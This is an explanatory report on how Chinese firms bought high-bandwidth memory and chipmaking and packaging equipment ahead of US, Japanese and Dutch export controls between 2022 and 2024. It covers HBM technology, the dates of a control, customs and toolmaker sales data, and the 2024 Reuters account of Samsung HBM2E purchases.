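# Chinese stockpiling of high-bandwidth memory and chip-packaging equipment before export controls

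## High-bandwidth memory, back-end tools and the dates of a control

Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese companies bought unusually large quantities of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and of machines for making, stacking and packaging chips. They expected the United States and its allies to cut off sales of these goods through export controls, which require a seller to get a government license before shipping a listed product to a given country or buyer. Governments take time to write such rules and agree on them with allies, and the goods stay legal to buy until the rules take effect.

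Purchases made before a control takes effect matter to any future AI agreement that starts with each party declaring what it holds. A country with a large undeclared stock of memory could later use it to build AI chips without making a new purchase that an inspector might notice. Even if the declaration were honest, the agreed baseline would include whatever the country had stockpiled.

### What the memory does

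An AI chip pairs a logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic, with memory that feeds it data. In nearly all advanced AI chips, that memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each unit of HBM, called a stack, has several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base die that routes signals in and out. An ordinary memory module has 64 data lines, according to SK Hynix, while a stack of the generations that Chinese firms bought has 1,024. HBM's bandwidth, the amount of data it can move per second, comes from this width rather than from especially fast lines: 1,024 lines running at 3.6 gigabits per second together carry about 461 gigabytes per second.

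A circuit board cannot fit that many wires, so the packaging plant mounts the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) points out that only two of the logic die's four edges are free for memory, because off-chip connections need the other two. Extra capacity therefore has to come from taller stacks.

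Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can run a language model. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip reads the model's weights from memory again, along with a growing record of the conversation. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes, memory that delivers 3.2 terabytes per second can supply them at most 32 times a second. That caps a single conversation at 32 tokens per second, or 16 at half the bandwidth, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Users served at the same time can share each read of the weights, but the chip still has to wait for it.

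Those two bandwidths belong to real chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. According to the research group Epoch AI (2026), the Ascend 910C of 2025 and the newer Ascend 950PR both have 128 gigabytes of memory, but the 950PR has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C. The newer chip probably lacks HBM, because Huawei could not get enough of it.

### Makers and generations

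Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars* lists three HBM manufacturers: South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron. The market research firm TrendForce projected that SK Hynix would account for 59 percent of shipments in 2025. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, entered the market late. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) put the three leaders more than two generations ahead of CXMT's HBM2, and Epoch AI judges that even at the start of 2026 CXMT made too little HBM to equip hundreds of thousands of Huawei chips. Chinese firms that wanted large quantities of HBM in 2023 or 2024 therefore had to import it.

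High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has progressed through HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and now HBM4. An HBM3E stack moves roughly two and a half times as much data per second as an HBM2E stack.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Capacity per stack (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256–307 | up to 8 |
| HBM2E | 410–461 | up to 16 |
| HBM3 | 717–819 | 16 or 24 |
| HBM3E | 1,024–1,254 | 24 or 36 |
| HBM4 | 2,048–2,560 | 36 or 48 |

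The bandwidths from HBM2E onward come from Hsu's *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (2025). The lower bandwidth for HBM2 comes from Rambus' *HBM3 Everything You Need to Know* and the higher one from Synopsys' *Ready for HBM2E?*. The capacities up to HBM3 come from AnandTech's *SK Hynix Publishes First Info on HBM3E Memory*, and those for HBM3E come from Micron. SK Hynix had 12-die stacks of HBM4, the newest generation, in production and was still qualifying 16-die stacks when it spoke at the Hot Chips conference, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

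The 36 gigabytes that Rambus lists for HBM2E is the maximum per stack, reached with twelve 24-gigabit dies. Epoch AI reports that the Samsung HBM Huawei stockpiled was largely HBM2E in stacks of eight dies, and eight 16-gigabit dies hold 16 gigabytes. Multiplying the number of these stacks by 36 gigabytes would overstate their total capacity by more than a factor of two. At 16 gigabytes per stack, the 910C's memory takes eight stacks, and an 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100's takes five.

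Chipmakers cannot freely swap one generation of HBM for another, so a count of stockpiled stacks is of little use unless it specifies the generation. HBM2E does not suit the Ascend 950DT, the HBM version of Huawei's 2026 chip, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to use its remaining HBM2E to make more of the older 910C.

US regulators also count in stacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) lets certain exporters send some HBM to outside packaging plants without a license, provided that the finished chips come back with as many stacks inside as the exporter sent out. A discrepancy above 1 percent stops further shipments to that plant or customer until the exporter has resolved it. (The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers most US export controls on commercial technology.)

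### How a stack is made

An HBM stack starts as a DRAM wafer, a disc of silicon on which lithography, etching and deposition machines build many identical memory dies. In *HBM*, the toolmaker Applied Materials counts about 700 process steps for conventional DRAM and about 19 more for HBM. Front-end equipment makes the circuits on the wafer, and back-end equipment is used for the steps after that.

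The first big addition is the through-silicon via (TSV), a vertical connection through the die. A plasma etcher cuts holes about 5 micrometers wide and less than 100 deep. Deposition tools line each hole with insulation and a thin metal seed layer, and a plating tool fills it with copper, ideally without voids, as Silicon Semiconductor's *Making sure that AI and High Bandwidth Memory stack up* describes. All of this is front-end work, and the wafer then gets the rest of its metal wiring. The vias still end far short of the other side of the wafer at this stage, because a standard wafer is 775 micrometers thick.

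Next, plating tools form small metal bumps on the front of the wafer, and a temporary bonder fixes the wafer to a carrier to support it during thinning. A grinder removes most of the silicon from the back. SemiWiki, reporting on a presentation by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, gives a thickness of about 60 micrometers after grinding and polishing. A second kind of etcher then performs a reveal etch, which removes the last silicon covering the copper and corrects unevenness left by the grinder. More bumps go on the back, the carrier comes off, and the dies are ready for stacking.

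Samsung and Micron join the dies with a thermocompression bonder, which presses each die in turn onto the one below at more than 300°C, through a film that fills the gap. SK Hynix melts the joints of the whole stack in one pass at a lower temperature and fills the gaps with a molding compound. It also buys thermocompression bonders. Hsu explains that its process for 12-die stacks presses each die down with mild heat and force before melting all the joints together. According to Patel and colleagues, the Korean firm Hanmi supplied all of SK Hynix's thermocompression bonders until late 2024.

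Errors at this step compound. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, a stack with eight bonds is good about 92 percent of the time, and one with twelve bonds about 89 percent. In the last back-end step before packaging, test equipment therefore checks every finished stack, so that a bad one does not ruin an interposer and the costly logic die next to it. The packaging plant then mounts the good stacks beside the logic die. The stacks can later be removed, and Patel and colleagues describe a trade in which buyers in China desolder HBM from imported packages and reuse it.

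The line between front end and back end is unclear for steps involving the through-silicon via (TSV). SK Hynix defines the front end as forming circuits on the wafer and the back end as packaging and test. But Patel and colleagues discuss the reveal etch under the front end, while Hsu counts carrier bonding and grinding as back-end steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the reveal etcher as a machine for packaging chips but lists it among wafer-processing tools. The sensible dividing point is the completion of the wafer's circuits, which makes the TSV etcher front-end equipment and the grinder, reveal etcher, bonder and tester back-end equipment. Import statistics rarely allow this distinction, since an imported etcher may be used for either kind of work.

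### The four dates of a control

Four dates determine how long buyers had to stockpile. The signal date is the day a credible public report or official statement first indicates that a control is coming. The publication date is the day the text becomes public. The compliance date is the day exporters must begin to obey the control. Some rules also include a savings clause, which lets goods already in transit complete their journey and sets a last lawful arrival date.

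The US rule on HBM shows how easily these dates get mixed up. The bureau's briefing slides, *Revisions/Additions to: Advanced Computing & SME Rule* (2024), give an effective date of December 2, 2024, when the text went on public inspection, and a "publication date" of December 5, when it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. For a buyer, the publication date that matters is December 2, because anyone could read the rule from then on. The compliance date for HBM was December 31, 29 days after the text became public. Cargo already aboard a carrier on January 6, 2025 could still arrive until February 3, 63 days after the text became public.

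A rule's effective date can be misleading, because exporters may not yet have to comply with most of the rule. The bureau did the same the following month with another rule, which took effect on January 13, 2025 but did not require compliance with most of its provisions until May 15 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Restrictions in a single package can also start on different days for different buyers. On December 2 the bureau added 140 organizations to its blacklist, the Entity List, and the restrictions applied to most of them immediately.

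Publication and compliance dates come from official documents, but choosing the signal date takes judgment. An analyst has to decide which press report was credible, and a supplier or well-connected customer may have known weeks earlier. Choosing an early rumor lengthens the period between the signal and the control, so more purchases count as advance buying.

### Telling a stockpile from ordinary buying

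Every manufacturer keeps some working inventory because deliveries run late and orders fluctuate. A stockpile is the extra stock a firm holds because it expects its supply to be cut. Customs data record what crossed the border and what it cost, but not why the firm bought it. A firm that is making more AI chips also needs more memory, so its imports rise in the same way.

The most direct evidence of stockpiling would be inventory days, which is stock on hand divided by average daily use. A hypothetical chipmaker that mounts 10,000 stacks a day would have a month's supply if it held 300,000, which is unremarkable. If it held 3 million, it would have 300 days' worth, which late deliveries could not explain. These figures are hard to get. Zakaria notes that CXMT rarely makes public statements, and much of China's chip industry is just as secretive.

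Inventory days also make little sense for machines, which do not get used up the way memory does. A better measure of stockpiling for a bonder or an etcher is whether anyone has installed it. Under the December 2024 US rule, moving a tool from a Chinese warehouse to the factory that was always meant to receive it does not count as a new transfer, so it needs no license. A company could therefore buy tools before its factory was finished.

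A second approach compares orders with known production needs. Making 100,000 Ascend 910Cs takes 800,000 stacks plus an allowance for breakage, and purchases well above that look like hoarding. This comparison works only if the production figure was not derived from the memory figure, and often it was. Epoch AI, for example, estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support, so using that estimate to calculate surplus memory would be circular.

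The comparison is harder still for tools, because China had its own reasons to build chip factories. Its official goal of replacing foreign semiconductor suppliers predates the modern controls, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which cites a 2015 roadmap with targets for 2025. A factory built under that policy buys imported machines whether or not anyone fears a ban.

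A fall in purchases after a rule takes effect could mean that buyers had moved their orders forward, but a ban also reduces purchases by itself. Air Freight News' *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in Q1* connected Samsung's early 2025 warning to US restrictions and gave China's share of the company's HBM sales as about 20 percent. Those sales would have suffered even if no Chinese customer had bought early. A fall in purchases is more informative for goods that stayed legal. HBM bonding tools were still outside the controls in late 2025, according to Zakaria, so a slump in Chinese orders for them after a date when buyers had feared new controls would point either to advance buying or to a factory that had all the bonders it needed.

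The choice of comparison year can also make imports appear to surge. Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar* (2024) reports Chinese tool imports of $25.9 billion in the first seven months of 2024, up 44 percent on a year earlier. The rise is 20 percent when compared with the $21.6 billion imported in the same months of 2022. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip imports boom as the country stockpiles before anticipated new sanctions* (2024) raises the same problem for chips, since companies ran down their inventories in 2023.

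What firms bought, and what they said about it, can reveal more than how much they spent. Pan reported in *Tech war* in 2023 that Chinese chipmakers were scrambling for equipment, spare parts and materials ahead of an expected agreement among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The spare parts are the most revealing of these items because a company that is only expanding mostly needs new machines, while one that expects to lose its supplier also has to keep its existing machines running.

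## 2022 to 2024: chipmaking-tool imports rise before new rules

In October 2022 the United States put broad limits on selling advanced chipmaking tools to China, and tightened them a year later. Japan and the Netherlands, the main suppliers outside the United States, also began controls, Japan in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September. Chinese tool imports were weak in the months after the first American rule, jumped in late 2023 and then stayed high.

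China imported nearly $40 billion of chipmaking tools in 2023, 14 percent more than in 2022, according to Chinese customs data. Imports picked up later in the year, from about $18 billion in the first seven months to about $22 billion in the last five. The 44 percent rise in the first seven months of 2024 is therefore measured against a low base.

| Year | Monthly average, January to July ($ billion) | Monthly average, August to December ($ billion) |
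|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.1 | about 2.7 |
| 2023 | about 2.6 | about 4.4 |
| 2024 | 3.7 | about 4.2 |

The last figure in the table is based on a 2024 total of $47.07 billion from TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). So by late 2024, imports were no higher than a year earlier.

Imports reached $4.3 billion in October 2023, up 79 percent from $2.4 billion in October 2022. Imports in October 2022, the month of the first American rule, were low for that year. Compared with the 2022 monthly average, October 2023 imports were up by a little under half, which is still a large increase. Customs officers record a machine when it arrives, often many months after the buyer ordered it, so some of the machines delivered in late 2023 must have been ordered before the Japanese and Dutch controls began.

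China's spending on chipmaking tools held roughly steady afterwards. Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* puts imports at $51.1 billion for 2025, up 4 percent and almost five times the level of a decade earlier. The industry association SEMI (2026), which counts toolmakers' billings instead of customs entries, reports $49.3 billion for China in 2025, down 0.5 percent.

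China's share of the world market for chipmaking equipment fell from about 42 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025, according to SEMI, because other countries started buying more. It was 30 percent in the first quarter of 2026, when China spent $10.99 billion, up 7 percent from a year earlier but down 16 percent from the previous quarter, according to TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*. SEMI reported in December that worldwide billings in the third quarter of 2026 were 45 percent higher than a year earlier. It expects China to remain the largest buyer through 2028.

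### What the customs figures count

Published totals for chipmaking-tool imports usually start from heading 8486 of the international customs code, which covers machines for making silicon wafers, chips and flat-panel displays. It also covers machines that make photomasks (the stencils used in lithography), assemble chips into packages or carry wafers around a factory, and parts and accessories for all of these. The same total can therefore include lithography machines, thermocompression bonders and deposition tools for television screens.

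Analysts can use the code's finer subheadings to exclude display-making machines. Back-end equipment is harder to separate because the subheading for chip-assembly machines also covers mask-making and wafer-handling equipment. Most testers and optical inspection tools fall outside the heading and are classified as measuring instruments. The totals are also not broken down by buyer, and they include machines that Samsung and SK Hynix import for their own memory factories in China.

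Compilers also differ in what they count as chipmaking equipment. Silverado's growth rate implies a 2024 total of about $49 billion, about $2 billion more than TrendForce's, and would raise the late-2024 monthly average from $4.2 billion to about $4.6 billion. The gap is wider for single countries. Silverado attributes 9 percent of 2025 imports, or $4.6 billion, to the United States. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* puts direct imports from the United States at about $2 billion, using a count that seems to include only the more important machines. Growth rates are therefore fairly reliable only when both figures come from the same compiler's series.

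### Lithography from the Netherlands

The Dutch company ASML has roughly 83 percent of the market for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers. ASML has never been free to sell its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China, so Chinese factories buy its older deep-ultraviolet machines. Of these, immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, print finer patterns than dry ones.

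The best data on these sales come from a congressional investigation. For the US House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025, investigators obtained sales records from ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.) Together these five make 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. China's share of the lithography machines that ASML sold, counted in units, doubled in two years:

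| Machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

By revenue, China's share in 2024 was only 36 percent, since the machines it may buy are much cheaper than the extreme-ultraviolet ones.

Sales of individual models fit advance buying well. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best immersion machines. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, dropped to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. A factory can use the 1980i to make 7-nanometer-class chips, though less efficiently. Most Chinese buyers could still get the 1980i without a license, but the United States had already begun to require one for shipments to certain advanced factories, so buyers could guess that wider restrictions might follow.

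China's share of dry machines also rose, from 36 to 64 percent, even though these machines were much further from any control because factories use them for older chips and the less demanding layers of newer ones. If fear of a ban had been the only reason to buy, that share should have risen only a little. Much of the rise probably came from companies equipping new factories for mature chips (older designs such as those in cars and appliances), which need both dry and immersion machines. China's share of immersion machines rose even faster, and advance buying explains that extra growth better than new factories do.

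### Stockpiles, new factories or late deliveries

The Washington think tank CSIS considers stockpiling the most likely reason toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere. In its view, Chinese firms bought equipment early because the US government had said since 2022 that it would update its controls every year. The best evidence is what toolmakers told investors. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" the equipment and spare parts they already had. A month later a Lam executive described several years of "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers.

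CSIS infers from these remarks that many of the machines were still waiting for installation. That is plausible, but nobody has published a count, and chip executives also talk about "digestion" after an ordinary building boom. A new tool can also be in a factory for a long time before it produces anything. *半导体设备企业三季报*, by the Chinese business reporter 张 (2026), gives a typical validation period of three to 24 months after delivery. The Lam remark is harder to explain in these ways because it refers to stocking up, which is different from slow installation.

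Chinese executives already feared being cut off before the 2022 rule, because the 2018 ban on selling American chips to the telecoms firm ZTE had alarmed them. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff working on replacing American equipment, though no significant US control applied to the company at the time.

The main rival explanation is that China was simply building factories. Both Silverado and SEMI connect the high spending of 2025 to capacity for older chips. CSIS favors the stockpiling explanation, but it notes that foreign chipmakers held back from investing in older chips because they feared Chinese overcapacity, which left China as the main customer for the equipment to make them. It also found that the three American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. Some of that growth came before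 the ZTE ban, so fear of controls cannot have caused all of it.

Huawei accounted for much of the factory construction. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the company and its network of factories spent $7.3 billion on wafer-processing tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That made Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer. It bought some of the tools to take apart and copy. It had good reason to buy the rest quickly, and could have ordered them two years early while still intending to use them in its factories.

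State subsidies explain how Chinese firms could afford to buy so much equipment at once, but they are little help in determining whether the firms were stockpiling machines or equipping factories, since the money could pay for either. Majority state-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. China launched the third round of its national chip fund, worth about $48 billion, in May 2024, too late to pay for the 2023 jump in imports, but the two earlier rounds had raised $52 billion.

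Some toolmakers gave the congressional investigators another explanation. They said that customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, and the toolmakers made up for the lost revenue by shipping orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. This fits the timing of the late-2023 jump. It also means that some equipment that arrived just as new controls were starting had been ordered before the first American rule.

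In fiscal 2024, China bought $38 billion worth of equipment and services from the five toolmakers, 39 percent of their revenue. The amount had grown by 66 percent since fiscal 2022 and the share by 56 percent, so in 2022 Chinese customers must have spent about $23 billion, a quarter of the total, and customers elsewhere about $69 billion. By 2024, customers elsewhere were spending about $60 billion. If Chinese purchases had stayed at $23 billion, weaker demand elsewhere would have raised China's share from 25 to 28 percent. The remaining 11 points came from China buying more, whether from new orders or old ones.

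A backlog of orders from 2021 and 2022 can hardly explain record imports in 2025. It also does not explain why orders for the 1980i nearly tripled in 2024, if the investigators meant new orders rather than deliveries. Their report is unclear on this.

China's share of revenue at five toolmakers rose as the two American and two allied rules came in. In fiscal 2024, according to TrendForce, it was 44 percent at Tokyo Electron, 42 percent at Lam, 41 percent at KLA, and 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials. These shares allow only a rough test of each rule, because a fiscal year can begin before a rule and end after it. The controls stopped sales of particular machines, including ASML's best immersion models, but Chinese customers spent more on equipment that remained legal.

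China's share of some toolmakers' revenue fell after the American rule of December 2024. China supplied 24 percent of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports that China supplied more than 40 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in fiscal 2025 and that the company's finance chief expected about 35 percent the following year. Earlier stockpiling could explain such a fall, but so could growth elsewhere. SEMI reports that equipment spending rose 90 percent in Taiwan and 26 percent in South Korea in 2025, which would have lowered China's share even if its purchases had not changed.

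The dollar totals are more informative, and they are evidence against a very large idle stock. Imports set a record in 2025 while Chinese factories were also buying more from Chinese toolmakers, so total demand must have kept growing. If Chinese firms had bought several years' worth of equipment in 2023 and 2024, they should have bought much less in 2025. CSIS put the domestic share of equipment purchases at 9.6 percent in 2023, while a broader estimate by the research firm Bernstein put it at 15 percent. By September 2026 it was about 23 percent by value, according to the Korean reporter 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*.

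Firms may have kept stockpiling through 2025, since they still had reason to fear controls, and the import totals cannot rule that out. It seems more likely that they bought most of the equipment to use in factories, ordered much of it earlier than they would have without the threat of controls, and left an unknown share uninstalled. The case for stockpiling is much stronger for particular machines, such as the 1980i, than for total imports.

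### How orders moved to Japanese and Dutch sellers

Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, and almost any complex tool contains a chip that qualifies. But when it applied the rule to a wide range of chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, on the understanding that allies would impose their own controls.

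Patel and colleagues argue that Chinese buyers exploit the delay between US export controls and allied ones. American firms have to stop selling when the United States announces a control, but Japan and the Netherlands follow six months later or not at all. In the meantime, a Chinese firm can place rush orders for years' worth of equipment with a Japanese supplier, which charges extra for fast delivery. Neither ally has matching controls on re-export, so a machine may also reach China through another country. According to SemiAnalysis, US controls come out on a known schedule, so buyers can plan for the delay before it starts.

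The first such gap ran from October 2022 until the Japanese and Dutch measures of mid-2023. Total imports in those months were lower than a year earlier, so they do not show a rush, although rush orders placed then may have arrived in the autumn.

Japan supplied $14.3 billion of China's chipmaking-tool imports in 2024, about 30 percent. The United States' share fell from 23 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2025, but much of that decline reflects where American companies ship from. Before Washington applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule strictly, some U.S. controls covered only goods shipped from the United States, and KLA's chief executive told investors in 2020 that the company also had factories in Israel and Singapore.

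CSIS compared the three American toolmakers' sales in China with tool exports from the United States to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016 and 3.1 times exports in 2024. China's tool imports from Singapore rose 17 percent in 2025, to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled, to $3.4 billion, according to KrASIA. The three American firms still earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, TrendForce reports. So they did not lose the Chinese market to allied competitors, although Chinese customers have started asking suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens from working on their orders.

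One group of customers, Chinese firms already on a US restricted list, did shift from American toolmakers to Dutch and Japanese ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the three American toolmakers' sales to such firms fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. (A footnote gives a 16 percent rise instead, but it seems to have swapped the report's two definitions of a restricted firm.) Over the same period, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to restricted firms more than tripled, reaching $2.98 billion for ASML and $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron in 2024.

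Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is a better guide than ASML's $2.98 billion to how much business could have moved from American firms. Tokyo Electron sells etching, deposition and cleaning tools in direct competition with Lam and Applied Materials. ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so most of its amount cannot have been business that an American firm lost. Even the $1.23 billion is an upper limit, since Tokyo Electron had Chinese customers long before the controls and would have kept many of them anyway.

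American firms could also still make some sales to restricted companies. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been on the Entity List since December 2020, but under a lenient licensing policy. One toolmaker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The government approved 110 and denied 22, and the other 64 were still pending or had been returned without a decision.

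Orders could also move to a different buyer while the seller stayed the same. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of Lam's Chinese revenue from firms on a restricted list at the time fell from 29 to 7 percent, while the share from all firms that were on a list by February 2025 rose from 39 to 59 percent. The later list includes the earlier names, so the share from customers who were not yet restricted but soon would be rose from about 10 to about 52 percent, or from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion.

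SwaySure and Pengxinxu, two Shenzhen chipmakers with ties to Huawei that Washington did not list until December 2024, were among the five toolmakers' main customers. The congressional investigators suspect that firms like these stepped in for companies already on the list. These firms may also have been stockpiling before they were listed themselves. But officials tend to list companies that are building advanced factories, which need a lot of equipment anyway.

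## Early to late 2024: Chinese firms buy HBM2E while a US rule is expected

Until December 2024, most Chinese companies could legally import HBM. The US rules of October 2022 and October 2023 covered AI processors, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and tools for making advanced chips, but set no country-wide limit on HBM. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a few restrictions on particular buyers and uses applied to HBM, but they were too minor to matter strategically, and Chinese firms could still buy "massive volumes". A Chinese chip designer could therefore import memory for a processor meant to replace the Nvidia chips its customers could no longer get.

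Huawei was an exception. Freifeld notes in *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China* that the United States had for several years used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to keep foreign-made chips from the company. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sold HBM to other Chinese customers, which passed it on to Huawei. A list of Samsung's Chinese buyers therefore does not reliably show who ended up with the memory.

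### The Reuters report of August 6, 2024

Much of what is publicly known about these purchases comes from one Reuters story, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024). Three unnamed sources told Reuters that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected the United States to restrict it. The companies had been buying more since early 2024. One of the sources said the increase had helped bring China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue to about 30 percent in the first half of the year.

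Most of the demand was for HBM2E. According to the story, the buyers included Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and Haawking, a chip-design start-up that had recently placed an order. It also mentioned satellite manufacturers. One source said Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend AI chip. Samsung declined to comment, and the four named buyers did not respond.

Some of the sources had been briefed on the sales, so they were probably well placed to know. But the 30 percent figure comes from one person, and Reuters gave no earlier share to compare it with. Reuters also wrote that the volume and value of the stockpiled memory were hard to estimate.

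Other estimates are lower. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* put China's share of Samsung's 2024 HBM revenue at 20 percent, and DIGITIMES attributed the same figure to analysts. According to The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*, South Korea's trade ministry said only that Samsung's HBM exports to China were small relative to its sales. That is compatible with either figure, because HBM was still a small part of Samsung's business.

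### Why Samsung was the seller

Chinese buyers had little choice of supplier. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China after Beijing banned its memory from critical infrastructure in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Weighs Restrictions on China’s Access To AI Memory Chips* (2024). SK Hynix had sold all of its 2024 HBM output and almost all of its 2025 output. It was also moving to newer generations and expected HBM3E to make up more than half of its 2024 HBM shipments, TrendForce reported.

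Samsung had plenty of HBM capacity but struggled to sell to the best customers. In March, TrendForce (2024) expected it to end the year with slightly more capacity than SK Hynix. But SK Hynix had over 90 percent of the market for HBM3, the generation AI chipmakers were then adopting. Nvidia reportedly cleared Samsung's HBM3 only in late July, and at first for a single product. Samsung was therefore still making HBM2E while much of the market moved to HBM3. TrendForce had forecast in 2023 that HBM3 would rise from 39 percent of HBM demand to 60 percent in 2024, TechPowerUp reported.

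Samsung went on to supply HBM3 for Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. Because the clearance came late, those sales can have contributed little before July, so they are unlikely to have distorted the 30 percent figure much.

Samsung does not seem to have been clearing out unwanted stock. In May, TrendForce (2024) reported that suppliers were raising 2025 prices by 5 to 10 percent for HBM2E as well as newer generations, whereas a glut would have pushed HBM2E prices down.

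Samsung also could not quickly make more. HBM takes more than two quarters to go from a blank wafer to a finished stack, so the stacks Samsung delivered in the first half of 2024 came from wafers it had started in 2023. By March 2024, customers had placed most of their orders for the year and could not cancel them. A Chinese firm that decided in June to stockpile could buy only what Samsung had in storage or already in production, unless it waited until about December.

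### The warnings in 2024

The year's first public warnings were general. In March, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the United States might tighten its chip controls (Calonzo and Heijmans, 2024, *U.S. will 'do whatever it takes' to curb China's access*). In early April, Fortune (2024) reported that American officials wanted South Korea to restrict equipment and technology for making advanced logic chips and DRAM. This request could suggest to buyers that Washington was worried about Chinese memory production, but it did not threaten purchases of finished Korean memory.

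On June 11, SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Weighs More Limits on China’s Access to Chips Needed for AI*, a Bloomberg story, described "early-stage conversations" about limiting HBM exports. Its sources did not know whether the talks would lead to a rule, and said that talks on restricting a new transistor design were further along. A week later, Bloomberg reported that Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, would ask Japan and the Netherlands to block equipment for making HBM, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China AI Chip Development Completely Blocked*. Chinese firms now had reason to fear losing both imported HBM and the tools to make their own, but they did not know when any restrictions would begin.

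On July 31, Bloomberg reported that the United States could restrict HBM2 and all later generations as soon as late August. For companies buying HBM2E, this was a much stronger warning than the one in June, because it covered that product and the restrictions could come within weeks. But officials had not made a final decision, and it was unclear what legal authority they would use over the two Korean manufacturers.

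The United States did not issue the expected rule in August. On September 10, Estevez said at a conference in Washington that HBM capacity should serve the United States and its allies, according to Jo (2024) in *US ups pressure on South Korea to join China chip curbs*. Korean chipmakers were still trying to work out what he meant the next day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Signals Additional Sanctions on Chinese HBM*. If the manufacturers could not tell whether a ban was close, their Chinese customers probably could not either.

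In late November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told its members in an email to expect HBM rules in December (Alper, *Chamber of Commerce sees new US export crackdown on China, email says*). On November 27, *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that new rules could come the following week. The timing had changed several times during months of internal deliberation, talks with Japan and the Netherlands, and lobbying by American toolmakers. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the controls on December 2, about three months after the date Bloomberg had first reported, which gave Chinese firms more time to buy HBM that they already knew was at risk.

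These dates don't fit the Reuters story well, because the first report of a possible HBM control came only 19 days before the end of the first half of 2024 and cannot explain purchases that picked up early in the year. Buyers may have expected a control anyway, since the US government had promised yearly updates to its rules and the lack of controls on HBM was an obvious gap. Some may have heard about the discussions before the press did, or buyers may simply have needed more memory.

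### How much HBM the 30 percent represents

Samsung did not publish its HBM revenue, but market estimates give a rough figure. Gartner (2025) forecast that worldwide HBM revenue would rise 66.3 percent to $19.8 billion in 2025, which implies $11.9 billion for 2024. In early 2024, TrendForce forecast a higher figure for that year of $16.9 billion, or 20.1 percent of expected DRAM sales of $84.2 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TrendForce "HBM Share in DRAM Sales to Rise to 20% This Year"*.

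TrendForce also forecast that SK Hynix would have 52.5 percent of the HBM market in 2024. If Micron kept the roughly 5 percent it had in 2023, Samsung would have about 42.5 percent.

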